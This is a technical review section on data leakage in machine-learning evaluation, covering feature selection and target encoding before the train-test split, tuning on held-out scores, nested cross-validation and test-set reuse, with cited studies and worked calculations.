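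Leakage from label-free preprocessing is larger in very small samples, but so are other sources of error. Roth subsampled 239 datasets and found that standardising on all rows inflated AUC by 0.005 at 50 rows, 0.002 at 200 and at most 0.001 at 500 or more. In the same-population simulations of Jaeger and colleagues with 100 rows, imputing before the split overstated R² by 0.003 to 0.009, while imputing inside the folds understated it by 0.003 to 0.011. Individual results vary much more than these averages. In 2024, Rosenblatt and colleagues predicted reasoning scores in samples of 100 children and found that leaky site correction changed r by anything from −0.13 to +0.06, although its average effect on the full datasets was near zero.

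The largest gap in the evidence is for datasets with far more features than rows, because theory predicts the most trouble there. Sharma's widest table has 150 columns and 800 rows, and Roth discarded 123 datasets for having too few rows, a single class or too many features. Hornung and colleagues and Demircioğlu did study such data. Both found that ordinary scaling is nearly harmless, but Hornung and colleagues found that PCA is not.

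Neither Roth nor Sharma measured variance filtering or the merging of rare categories, two of Moscovich and Rosset's three examples. Hornung and colleagues found that variance filtering had a negligible effect, but they called that test preliminary and used only a few datasets. The only evidence on merging rare categories comes from the formula and the simulations, which indicate that the risk is in tables with only a handful of rows per category.

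## Feature selection and target encoding before the split

Some preprocessing steps use the labels as well as the features. Feature selection keeps only the columns that best predict the label. Target encoding replaces each category in a column, such as a postcode, with the average label of the rows in that category. Analysts often run these steps alongside scaling and imputation, before they fit a model. If they also run them before the split, the test labels influence the features, and a model with no skill can score very well on the test set.

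### Picking columns is part of fitting the model

In scikit-learn code, feature selection looks just like scaling, because each takes one line and turns one table into another. Demircioğlu (2021), in *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation*, noted that some published diagrams of the radiomics workflow make selection look like a preprocessing step for the whole dataset, with cross-validation starting afterwards. For about a dozen radiomics studies, Demircioğlu could not tell whether the researchers had selected features before cross-validation or had only described their work badly.

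A linear model that uses 100 of 5,000 columns is equivalent to one that uses all 5,000 with 4,900 coefficients set to zero. If the labels determine which coefficients are zero, choosing the columns is a large part of fitting the model. An analyst who uses test labels to choose the columns has therefore trained on the test rows, even if the later fit excludes them.

### 5,000 columns of noise

The standard demonstration comes from the 2009 textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. Its simulated table has 50 rows in two equal classes and 5,000 columns of random numbers unrelated to the class. The analyst keeps the 100 columns that correlate best with the class over all 50 rows, then cross-validates a nearest-neighbour classifier using only those columns. This classifier gives each held-out row the class of the most similar training row. Any classifier would get half of all new rows wrong,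 but the average cross-validated error over 50 simulations was 3%.

A rough calculation explains the apparent skill. Over 50 rows, the correlation between a random column and the class varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The 2% of columns with the strongest correlations have absolute values of at least 0.33, and about 0.37 on average. If a column has correlation r with two equally sized classes, the class averages lie 2r/√(1 − r²) standard deviations apart, which is 0.8 for r = 0.37. Combining k unrelated columns multiplies the separation by √k. With 100 columns, the two classes lie about eight standard deviations apart in these 50 rows, although there is no separation in the population.

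Cross-validation cannot expose this because the analyst used the held-out rows to choose the columns, so those rows follow the same chance pattern. If the analyst instead chose the columns separately for each fold, using only its 45 training rows, the chance correlations would not carry over to the five held-out rows, and the error would return to about 50%.

Stanford's *K-fold cross-validation*, a page of course notes, describes a version with 200 people and 1,000 random genes, of which the 20 most significant are selected, and also gives an error of 3%. The same arithmetic gives an error of about 20%, because the selected genes would have correlations of about 0.19 and the classes would lie about 1.7 standard deviations apart. The 3% was probably carried over from the textbook's example. An error of 20% would still be badly misleading, since the true error is 50%.

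### The gene-expression studies of 2002

Researchers made this mistake in cancer studies around 2000. Microarrays let laboratories measure thousands of genes in a few dozen tissue samples, and several groups reported that two or three genes could identify a cancer almost perfectly. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, reanalysed two of the datasets, one with 62 colon samples and 2,000 genes and the other with 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 genes.

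Ambroise and McLachlan first repeated the procedure behind the reports, which picked genes one at a time using all the samples, then left out one sample at a time and predicted it from the rest without choosing the genes again. With three genes, the error was 6.5% on the colon data and zero on the leukaemia data. When they repeated the gene selection inside each fold, the errors rose to about 15% and 5%. They acknowledge that a small leak remains even in these corrected errors, because they had first cut each dataset to 400 genes using all the samples to save computing time.

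In their most convincing test, they shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times, so that no gene had any real connection with the labels, and ran a support vector machine that repeatedly dropped the least useful genes. The leaky error averaged close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight, while the corrected estimates were between 40% and 45%. Always answering "tumour" would have been wrong for 35% of the samples, so the corrected estimates rightly showed no skill.

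### Measured inflation where features outnumber rows

Datasets with far more features than samples are still common in medicine, and selecting features before the split still inflates scores on them substantially. Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, used blood samples from 40 people with Parkinson's disease and 19 without, each with 22,277 gene-expression measurements. They ranked the measurements by how strongly they differed between patients and controls. The AUC was 0.711 when they ranked within each training fold and 0.998 when they ranked on all 59 people.

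They also ranked the measurements by variance, ignoring the diagnosis, and doing this before the split did not inflate the scores. Both comparisons used the same people, folds and type of model, so the difference must come from using the diagnosis labels.

In 2021, Demircioğlu compared feature selection before and within cross-validation on ten public radiomics datasets, using seven selection methods and seven classifiers. Selecting features before cross-validation raised the best AUC on every dataset, by 0.02 to 0.149 and by about 0.09 on average. The inflation was larger on datasets with fewer rows per feature (correlation −0.72). The table lists seven of the ten datasets and the Parkinson's result.

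| Data | Rows | Features per row | Clean AUC | Leaky AUC | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood, Parkinson's (Datta and Miranda Soberanis) | 59 | 378 | 0.711 | 0.998 | 0.287 |
| Prostate MRI, Toivonen (Demircioğlu) | 100 | 71 | 0.854 | 1.000 | 0.146 |
| Glioma MRI (Demircioğlu) | 51 | 7.8 | 0.865 | 0.972 | 0.107 |
| Lung CT, Moffitt (Demircioğlu) | 183 | 5.5 | 0.621 | 0.770 | 0.149 |
| Lung CT, Harvard (Demircioğlu) | 293 | 3.4 | 0.636 | 0.765 | 0.130 |
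| Thyroid ultrasound (Demircioğlu) | 768 | 1.2 | 0.631 | 0.698 | 0.067 |
| Prostate MRI, Song (Demircioğlu) | 260 | 1.0 | 0.965 | 0.985 | 0.020 |
| Lung PET (Demircioğlu) | 262 | 0.4 | 0.646 | 0.687 | 0.041 |

The top two leaky scores were at or near the maximum of 1, which may have limited the largest inflations. In both of Demircioğlu's arms, the reported score is also the best of many models, which is another leak, so the scores in the clean column are probably somewhat too high.

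A newer radiomics study of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, found an even larger gap. In *Nested Cross-Validation Reveals Performance Inflation in MRI Radiomics for Early Mortality Prediction* (2026), selecting features before cross-validation inflated the AUC by up to 0.223 for predicting death within a year and by 0.073 for early death. Models that used only clinical information had no selection step, and their scores did not change.

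### Why weak models gain the most

In 2024, Rosenblatt and colleagues found that the effect of leaky feature selection depended heavily on what they were predicting from brain scans. The results below are from their smallest dataset.

| Label | Clean r | Rise from leaky selection |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Reasoning score | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.47 |

The scans said nothing useful about attention problems, but the leaky model appeared to predict them moderately well, with r = 0.48.

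Part of the reason is that a better model leaves less variance to explain. The square of r is the share of the label's variance that a linear function of the predictions can explain, so the leak explained 0.48², or 23%, of the variance in attention problems. If it also explained 23% of the variance that the clean model left over for age and reasoning, r would rise by 0.05 for age and 0.25 for reasoning. For age, the clean model explains 64% of the variance, and 23% of the remaining 36% adds about 8 points, which raises r from 0.80 to 0.85. The same calculation for reasoning raises r from 0.30 to 0.55. The estimated rise is smaller for age than for reasoning, as observed, but both estimates are larger than the observed rises of 0.03 and 0.17.

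The way selection works may explain the rest. With about 500 participants, chance gives an unrelated feature a correlation of around 0.04 with the label. If many features have a real correlation of 0.3 with age, they fill the top of the list whether or not the analyst includes the held-out participants. When no feature has any real correlation, as seems nearly true for attention problems, chance determines which features reach the top.

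This makes the leak especially dangerous for research, because it inflates the weakest findings most. The inflation of r ranged from 0.03 to 0.52 over all datasets and labels and was smallest in the largest dataset. The leak also changes the model's coefficients, so a researcher reading them could identify the wrong brain connections as predictive. Across the datasets, the coefficients after leaky selection had a median correlation of 0.39 to 0.72 with the clean model's, the lowest of any leak that Rosenblatt and colleagues tested.

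### Feature selection on ordinary tables

Selecting features before the split barely inflates scores on tables with many more rows than features. Roth (2026) tested a wrapper, a method that chooses columns by fitting models on different subsets of them and comparing the results. Running it before the split inflated AUC by an average of 0.001 on 72 datasets with fewer features than rows. The average was 0.018 on 49 datasets with a feature-to-row ratio (p/n) above 0.1, and inflation reached 0.10 on individual datasets with about as many features as rows. The criteria for the two groups overlap, so these results don't give an exact threshold.

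Ordinary tables are safer because their chance correlations are smaller. With 18 columns and 1,900 rows, the typical table in Roth's corpus, the largest correlation that pure noise produces is about 0.05. With 5,000 columns and 50 rows, it is about 0.50. Rows matter much more than columns here. Cutting the 5,000 columns to 500 lowers the largest chance correlation only to about 0.43, whereas raising the 50 rows to 500 lowers it to about 0.17. Both changes reduce the ratio of columns to rows (p/n) tenfold, so p/n is an imperfect guide to the size of the leak, though still a useful warning sign.

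Sharma (2026) measured an average inflation of 1.93 AUC points, but added at least 150 noise columns to every dataset to make the leak possible. Logistic regression and nearest-neighbours gained about 2.5 points each and random forests only 0.74, perhaps because a forest can ignore many useless columns.

The differences between datasets show how artificial the average inflation in this experiment is. The iris data has four real features, so at least 21 of the 25 selected columns were noise, and the inflation was 4.94 points. Without the added columns, the clean AUC on this dataset was 0.991, which left less than one point to gain, so the noise must have lowered the clean score. On the breast cancer data, which has 30 real features, the inflation was negligible. The average shows how much the leak can inflate scores when a small table has many useless added columns, which is often the case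 in effect in genomics.

### Selecting inside the folds

As with scaling, the remedy is to repeat the step in every training portion. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical research, extends this to choices about the step itself, so using the data to decide how many columns to keep calls for nested cross-validation.

Selection inside the folds usually picks different columns each time. Ambroise and McLachlan warned that two such lists of genes might have only a few in common. But the folds are there to estimate how well the whole procedure works, and the analyst can still run it once on all the rows to get the final list and model. That final model is the same whether the cross-validation was leaky or clean, and only the reported score differs.

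Refaeilzadeh and colleagues, cited by Demircioğlu, argued that selecting features inside the folds wastes data when the dataset is small, because each selection uses only part of the rows, which biases the score downward. This bias is real, but ten-fold cross-validation withholds only a tenth of the rows from each selection. Leakage can bias the score far more, as in the shuffled-label test, where it turned an error of more than 40% into one near zero.

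### How a label gets into its own feature

Many models need numeric inputs, so analysts convert categories such as postcodes or job titles to numbers. Giving each of 3,000 postcodes its own column makes the table very wide. Target encoding uses a single column instead. If 3 of the 10 patients in a postcode are ill, every patient there gets the value 0.3.

When the analyst computes these averages before the split, each test row's own label goes into its feature. For a row in a category of c rows,

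encoded value = (1/c) · (own label) + ((c − 1)/c) · (average label of the other rows).

The row's own label therefore has a weight of 1/c. Suppose half of all patients are ill and the category is unrelated to illness. With c = 2, an ill patient has an encoded value of either 0.5 or 1, depending on the label of the other patient in the category, and a healthy patient has either 0 or 0.5. Comparing an ill patient with a healthy one from another category gives four equally likely cases. The ill patient has the higher value in three and ties in one, so this uninformative column has an AUC of 0.875.

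With c = 50, the patient's own label moves the average by only 0.02. The other 49 labels make it vary with a standard deviation of about 0.07, which hides most of that shift, so the column's AUC is about 0.58.

Sharma tested this in 2026 with logistic regression, adding a random category to each of the eight datasets and varying the number of rows per category. The third column of the table extends the calculation above to Sharma's category sizes.

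| Rows per category | Weight of own label | AUC of the leaked column alone | Measured inflation (AUC points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 5.87 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

The measured inflation is much smaller than you might expect from the third column, partly because the real features already gave high scores on most datasets. Sharma also used smoothing, which pulls the averages of small categories towards the overall average and so reduces the weight of a row's own label. As categories grow from 2 to 50 rows, the weight falls 25-fold but the inflation falls only about tenfold. Averages over larger categories are less noisy, so a model can still use a small shift.

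More data doesn't necessarily reduce the inflation. In Sharma's main experiment, which had about five rows per category, the largest inflation was 9.79 points, on the largest of the eight datasets, a 6,366-row survey about extramarital affairs. If new rows bring new categories, as new customers bring new customer numbers, categories stay the same size and each label keeps the same weight in its category's encoding.

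Target encoding can also leak labels within the training set. If a training row's encoding includes its own label, the encoded column is more predictive during fitting than it will be for new rows, so the model relies on it too much. Sharma's clean version therefore encoded each training row from the other training rows in its category, and each test row from the training rows only. CatBoost, a widely used library for boosted decision trees, handles this problem by putting the rows in a random order and encoding each one from the rows before it.

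### Where target encoding belongs

Roth measured target encoding on real categories rather than planted ones. Across 1,208 datasets with categorical columns, computing each category's average label from all the rows, including the test rows, inflated AUC by 0.021 on average and raised it on 80% of the datasets (d_z = 0.46). The effect was about 35 times that of converting categories to numbers without using the labels.

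Sharma's average for target encoding, 2.42 points, is close to Roth's 2.1, but this is partly a coincidence because Sharma's figure depends on the choice of five rows per category.

Target encoding doesn't fit neatly into Roth's taxonomy. It leaks test data through the same mechanism as scaling, but it inflates scores about as much as choosing a model by its held-out score. Roth calls it a hybrid, groups it with the selection leaks because of the size of its effect, and suggests "label-conditioned estimation" as an alternative for readers who prefer to classify strictly by mechanism.

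It seems better to classify target encoding and supervised feature selection as preprocessing leakage, based on their mechanism, but in a separate category for steps that use labels. If a taxonomy is supposed to predict a leak's size from its mechanism, reclassifying an exception because of its size hides a failed prediction. As Roth points out, the remedy is also the same as for scaling, which is to fit the encoder inside each fold. Looking at the test score only once would not remove the leak. Roth's finding that estimation leaks are negligible is about the label-free steps.

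Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy gives feature selection its own code, L1.3, but target encoding would join scaling and oversampling in the already mixed L1.2.

### Predicting civil war

Imputation can also use labels, and the best-known case of leakage in political science may be an example. The studies involved predicted whether a civil war would break out in a given region and period, using features such as GDP, poverty and whether the country was a democracy. In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan examined the 12 studies that had used a train-test split and shared their complete code and data. Four contained leaks, and those four were the only ones that claimed that complex models such as random forests beat logistic regression.

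Muchlinski and colleagues filled in missing values in the training and test rows together. Colaresi and Mahmood reused an imputed dataset incorrectly, as did Wang. The fourth study's features included proxies for the outcome. After correction, the complex models performed no better than logistic regression in three of the studies, and in Wang's their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The leaks had raised the scores of both kinds of model, but the complex models gained more because they fit spurious patterns more easily.

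Leakage from imputation is particularly hard to fix when someone else has already filled in the dataset. Refitting every pipeline step in each fold cannot undo the imputation, because the table has no gaps left to fill. The analyst needs the original data.

The harm from joint imputation depends on whether the imputer uses the outcome. An imputer that ignores the outcome might fill in a missing GDP with a value typical of similar countries. One that uses it can fill in a value typical of countries where war broke out, and a model can then recover the label from the GDP column. Some tools, such as the rfImpute function in R's randomForest package, require the label as an input.

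Kapoor and Narayanan don't say whether the civil-war imputation used the outcome. The size of the correction suggests it did, since imputing without labels before the split changed scores by about 0.01 or less in experiments by Jaeger and colleagues and by Sharma. But those experiments split the rows at random or by group and didn't use records of the same countries over many years. With such records, even a label-free imputer could carry information between neighbouring years on opposite sides of the split.

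## Tuning and choosing a model on held-out scores

Selection leakage happens when an analyst picks settings, algorithms, random seeds or a stopping point by held-out score and then reports that score as if the model had been fixed in advance. Even if the analyst keeps every test row out of preprocessing and fitting, this is still training on the test set, because the test labels shape the final model through the scores used to choose it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

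### The best of ten equally good models

Suppose an analyst has trained ten models, each of which would be right on exactly 80% of new rows. On a test set of N rows, the measured accuracy of each model varies around 0.80 with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/N), which is 0.028 for 200 rows. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best of the ten models will therefore show an accuracy of about

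0.80 + 1.54 × 0.028 ≈ 0.84.

With 10,000 test rows, the standard error is 0.004 and the highest score is about 0.806. Each of the ten scores is an unbiased estimate on its own, but the largest is biased upward. This bias grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks quickly with the number of test rows.

| Models compared | Expected maximum (standard errors above the mean) | Best score, 200 rows | Best score, 10,000 rows |
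|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.816 | 0.802 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.844 | 0.806 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.871 | 0.810 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.892 | 0.813 |

*Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) makes the same argument without assuming a normal distribution. If each candidate's estimated error is equally likely to fall above or below the true error, and the estimates are independent, the lowest of K estimates is below the true error with probability 1 − (1/2)^K, which is 99.9% for ten candidates.

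Real candidates are rarely independent, because they learn from the same training rows and usually fail on the same difficult test rows. A test set with many easy rows raises all ten scores together, which doesn't help any one model win. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). When two models have independent errors and an accuracy of 0.80, exactly one of them is right on 32% of rows. If that happens on only 8% of rows, ρ is 0.75, and the best of ten such models on 200 rows scores about 0.82 instead of 0.84.

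Because candidates also differ in quality, choosing by test score finds a better model but overstates how good it is. If one model is far ahead of the rest, it is chosen regardless of noise in the scores, and its score is almost unbiased. The bias is largest when many candidates are nearly tied.

### Tuning on the folds that supply the score

The same thing happens inside cross-validation when an analyst tries fifty settings on the same five folds and reports the best setting's average score. No model trains on the rows used to score it, so the code appears free of leakage.

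In 2006 Varma and Simon measured this bias on simulated datasets, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 random features, so any classifier's true error was 50%. They used cross-validation to tune a support vector machine and shrunken centroids, a method that pulls the class averages together and assigns each sample to the nearest one. For the support vector machine, they reselected the features each time they left out a sample, so that feature selection could not cause the bias. The best setting's cross-validated error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for the support vector machine. For each classifier, the estimate was more than 20 percentage points too low on over a fifth of the datasets.

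These figures fit the calculation for the best of K. With 40 samples and a true error of 50%, the standard error is about 7.9 points. Ten independent candidates would give a bias of 1.54 standard errors, or 12.2 points, and about four would give 8.3 points. Varma and Simon tried a wide range of settings, but neighbouring settings produce similar models, so a long search has the same effect as a small number of independent attempts.

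### Nested cross-validation, step by step

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the rows into outer folds, for example five, and set one aside.
2. Divide the remaining rows into inner folds. Score every setting by cross-validation on these inner folds and keep the best.
3. Fit a model with that setting on all the rows outside the held-out outer fold.
4. Score this model once on the held-out fold.
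5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for each outer fold and average the scores.
6. To get the model for actual use, run the tuning once more on all the rows.

The outer folds may choose different settings, so their average score estimates how well the whole procedure works, including tuning, rather than how well any one setting works. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) notes that nested cross-validation takes more computing time. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 50 settings, the inner search needs 1,250 fits, compared with 250 for ordinary five-fold cross-validation.

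Varma and Simon made nested cross-validation widely known, but *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces it to the statistician Stone, who called it "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice" decades earlier. In Varma and Simon's simulations, nested cross-validation gave an average error of 54.2% on data with no real difference between the classes. When ten of the 6,000 features differed between the classes, it estimated the support vector machine's error at 35.3%, against a true error of 32.0%.

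They attributed both overestimates to the outer loop training on 39 samples instead of 40. That may explain the gap on the informative data, but a smaller training set cannot make a classifier worse than chance when there is nothing to learn. A more likely cause is that leaving one sample out of a balanced 20/20 set makes its class the minority among the other 39, which can bias the classifier towards the wrong class. Larger outer folds with the same class mix would avoid this.

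Cawley and Talbot (2010) explained why tuning can also lead to a worse model. The cross-validated error that guides the search is a noisy estimate, so a search that can adjust enough settings fits the noise. They compared two versions of a kernel classifier, one with a single width for all features and one with a separate width for each. The flexible version had the lower error on the folds used for tuning, but under nested cross-validation the simple version was significantly better on seven of 13 datasets and significantly worse on only one.

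### The case for a single loop

Cawley also co-wrote the best-known argument against routine nesting, *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (Wainer and Cawley, 2018). Wainer and Cawley accept that the tuned score from a single loop is too high, but ask whether it still leads to the right choice of algorithm. It will if the bias is about the same for every algorithm.

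A 2018 study compared 12 algorithms on 115 two-class datasets. It split each dataset in half six times, chose an algorithm on one half with single-loop and with nested cross-validation, and tested both choices on the other half. The two methods chose the same algorithm 62% of the time, against 8% for random choices. Among the three strongest algorithms (random forests, gradient boosting and support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel), they agreed 71% of the time. When they disagreed, their choices usually differed in accuracy by less than the error nested cross-validation made in predicting accuracy on the other half.

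Their results support a single loop for someone who wants a good model and won't quote the score. Wainer and Cawley exclude researchers who want to show that one algorithm beats another, because the choice between a single loop and nesting can change the ranking. In their experiments, gradient boosting, which had the most settings to tune, came first by average rank under the single loop but third under nesting. Wainer and Cawley tested algorithms with at most three settings each and were less confident about algorithms with very different numbers of settings, such as deep networks.

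Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often tuning makes the model itself worse. They reanalysed seven large collections of tuning runs and looked for cases where the search passed over a better setting because another had a luckier validation score. This happened in about 40% of the runs where tuning offered a noticeable benefit. In about 10% of runs, the final model was worse on new data than the model from the first setting tried. The frequency ranged from almost no runs to more than half, depending on the collection.

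Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) ran the most direct recent test of tuning on the test set in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 neural networks on two image or signal benchmarks and three language tasks. For each of eight architectures per benchmark, they drew 30 fresh data splits and trained 30 random hyperparameter settings on each. On each split, they compared the test score of the setting that did best on the test set with that of the setting that did best on a separate validation set. Both settings come from the same 30 models, so the legitimate benefit of tuning cancels out, and the gap measures the inflation from the leak much more cleanly than a comparison with a randomly chosen model would.

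The gap was statistically significant on all five benchmarks, which was almost guaranteed because the highest test score among 30 models can't be lower than the score of any other model in the group. Its size is more informative, and Fregonara and colleagues describe it as frequently small compared with the variation between data splits. In many cases, both rules picked the same model. Tuning every architecture on the test set barely changed their ranking.

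### Roth's best of ten configurations

Roth's experiments on ordinary tabular data give much larger figures. The pool had 19 configurations, made up of nine random forests, five logistic regressions and five decision trees. The leaky arm drew some of them at random and kept the one with the highest test AUC, while the clean arm took one at random.

| Configurations tried | Mean inflation (AUC) | Share of datasets with inflation |
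|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.021 | 20% |
| 2 | −0.002 | 33% |
| 5 | +0.022 | 84% |
| 10 | +0.040 | 92% |
| 15 | +0.043 | 92% |
| 19 | +0.044 | 92% |

Choosing the best of ten models added 0.040 AUC on average, one of the largest and most consistent effects in the study (d_z = 0.93). Part of that gain is a real benefit of comparing models, since the pool mixes single decision trees with random forests, which usually perform better.

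With one configuration tried, both arms pick at random, so the mean difference in the top row of the table should be zero, but it is −0.021. Roth suggests that this may be sampling noise. However, with d_z = −0.56 over 2,047 datasets, the mean lies about 25 standard errors below zero, so the two arms must differ in something other than selection. Roth also describes the experiment as choosing by test score "rather than by honest cross-validation". If the clean arm did choose its configuration by cross-validation, it would beat a single random pick and lose to the best of ten test scores, which is the pattern in the table. Less of the +0.040 would then come from honest model choice than if the clean arm had picked at random.

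A rough calculation limits how much the leak itself can inflate the score. For a table with 1,900 rows, balanced classes and an AUC of 0.85, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.009 when scored on all the rows and about 0.020 when scored on a fifth of them. The best of ten equally good, independent models would then score 0.014 or 0.031 too high on average, and less if their errors are correlated. Smaller tables raise the corpus average, but the noise in a typical table doesn't seem large enough to explain a gain of 0.040.

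### Roth's split into noise and real differences

Roth concludes instead that about 90% of the gain at the median table size is noise. This estimate comes from a separate experiment that repeated the comparison on subsamples of different sizes. Roth assumes that models differing only in their random seed have the same true AUC, so the gain from choosing the best of ten seeds is entirely noise. Roth then subtracts that noise from the gain for ten configurations and attributes the rest to real differences between them, which Roth calls diversity.

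| Rows | Gain, best of 10 configurations | Gain, best of 10 seeds | Roth's noise share | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.126 | 0.152 | 95% | 232 |
| 200 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 100% | 239 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 94% | 239 |
| 2,000 | 0.053 | 0.059 | 88% | 239 |
| 5,000 | 0.036 | 0.007 | 16% | 151 |
| 10,000 | 0.039 | 0.005 | 10% | 152 |
| 50,000 | 0.037 | 0.004 | 9% | 94 |
| 100,000 | 0.035 | 0.003 | 8% | 94 |

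The general pattern is believable, because noise shrinks as test sets grow, while a random forest that really is better than a logistic regression stays better. At 100,000 rows, nearly all of the remaining 0.035 is real improvement, and Roth is right that it isn't leakage.

The evidence for the 90% figure for ordinary tables is much weaker. Roth warns that nobody tested the assumption that models with different seeds have the same true AUC. The percentages also don't follow from the stated method. With ten seeds and ten configurations, the noise share should be the seed gain divided by the configuration gain, which is above 100% in every row up to 2,000. The published shares are about 0.79 times that ratio, and the paper doesn't explain the factor. A ratio above 100% means the seeds overstate the noise in choosing a configuration.

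The sharp drop between 2,000 and 5,000 rows is also suspicious, because the 2,000-row result uses the 239 datasets with at least 2,000 rows and the 5,000-row result uses those with at least 10,000. If noise falls with the square root of the number of rows, a seed gain of 0.059 at 2,000 rows should become about 0.037 at 5,000, but Roth measured 0.007.

Roth's main experiment is also evidence against the idea that nine tenths of the gain is noise at 1,900 rows. If it were, the gain should be clearly larger on small tables than on large ones. Over the 2,047 datasets, however, the gain from choosing among ten configurations is almost unrelated to the number of rows (correlation −0.04 with its logarithm). The evidence shows that noise dominates at 50 rows and is negligible at 100,000, but its share in between is uncertain.

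### Choosing the best random seed

Someone who trains a model with ten seeds and reports the best score has selected among ten versions of it. The proper score to report is the average over seeds, or the score from a single seed fixed in advance.

In one of Roth's experiments, choosing the best of ten seeds inflated AUC by 0.045. In another, on 1,965 datasets, it inflated the AUC of random forests by 0.016 and had no effect on logistic regression. The random forest results are almost exactly what best-of-K selection would produce if AUC had a standard deviation of 0.0105 across seeds.

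| Seeds tried | Measured inflation, random forest | Prediction with a standard deviation of 0.0105 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

An inflation of 0.045 from ten seeds would need a standard deviation of about 0.029, nearly three times as large. Roth quotes both results in the discussion without reconciling them. Perhaps the seed in the +0.045 experiment also changed how the rows were split, which would add variation from the split to variation from training, but Roth doesn't say so. The 0.016 figure is safer because it belongs to a named algorithm and agrees with the arithmetic. The choice of figure also changes the estimate of how much of the gain from ten configurations is noise rather than real differences. If the noise at the median table size were 0.016 instead of 0.045, it would account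 for about 40% of that gain.

### Stopping early and screening algorithms

Boosted trees and neural networks train in rounds, and too many rounds can lead to overfitting. Analysts therefore often monitor the error on held-out rows and keep the model from the round with the lowest error. If those are the test rows, each round adds another model to choose from by test score. Roth measured the inflation from this choice on 2,047 datasets and found an average of 0.008 AUC, with inflated scores on 76% of the datasets.

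The effect is small for a procedure that may compare hundreds of versions, probably because successive versions differ little and their scores rise and fall together. Some of the 0.008 may also be real improvement. If the clean arm trained for a fixed number of rounds, stopping at a sensible point would improve the model even without a leak.

This leak is common in deep learning. Fregonara and colleagues list well-known code that has it, including the official ImageNet example for the neural network library PyTorch. The example scores the model on the validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. Researchers then often report the score on those same images, because the official test labels are not public.

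Screening means trying several algorithms and keeping the best. Roth reports that it inflates AUC by 0.013, the same for one, five or eleven algorithms. Roth explains that the algorithms' errors are highly correlated, so trying more of them hardly raises the best score, and that even a single evaluation on the test set is selection bias.

The second claim is wrong, because an analyst with one candidate has nothing to choose between. In the other experiment, where the result for one configuration was −0.021, Roth treats the same comparison as having a mean of zero by construction. Correlated errors cannot explain the constant value either, since trying eleven algorithms should at least find some that really are better than a single one. The 0.013 is therefore little evidence about screening, because it probably comes from a fixed difference between the two arms or from a setting for the number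 of algorithms that had no effect in the code.

### Many researchers, one test set

On a public benchmark, a whole research community takes part in selection, as thousands of teams score their models on the same rows and build on whatever scored well. This could be worse than choosing the best of a fixed list of models, because each new model can depend on all the earlier scores. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) distinguishes this adaptive use of the test set from designing all the models before looking at it.

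Adaptivity, or using earlier scores to build later submissions, can inflate a score much more than picking the best of many submissions. Suppose someone submits 1,000 sets of random guesses for 10,000 test rows with balanced yes-or-no labels. The best set will score about 51.6%. They then reverse the answers of every set that scored below 50% and take a majority vote of all 1,000 sets on each row. Each set is now right slightly more often than chance on these rows, and the vote adds up those small advantages. The combined answers will score about 60% on the test set, but still 50% on new rows.

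In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed a defence called the reusable holdout. A program compares each model's scores on the training set and the holdout, and analysts see only what the program returns. If the scores roughly agree, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they disagree, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and counts this against a fixed limit. Adding noise, a technique from differential privacy, hides the influence of individual rows, so the holdout stays valid for many more questions than it otherwise would.

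In practice, reuse has done much less damage than the theory allows. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set than on the original. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and Fregonara and colleagues also attribute most of the drop to a change in the data. Roth, however, cites the drop as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the original scores.

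The ranking of models supports that explanation. Accuracy on the new images rose in a nearly straight line with accuracy on the old ones, and the order of the models stayed almost the same. If researchers had fitted their models to the old test images, the most overfitted models should have lost the most accuracy and fallen in the ranking. The number of images also makes large selection effects unlikely. With 50,000 images and an accuracy of 75%, the best of 1,000 equally accurate, independent models would score only 0.6 points above its true accuracy.

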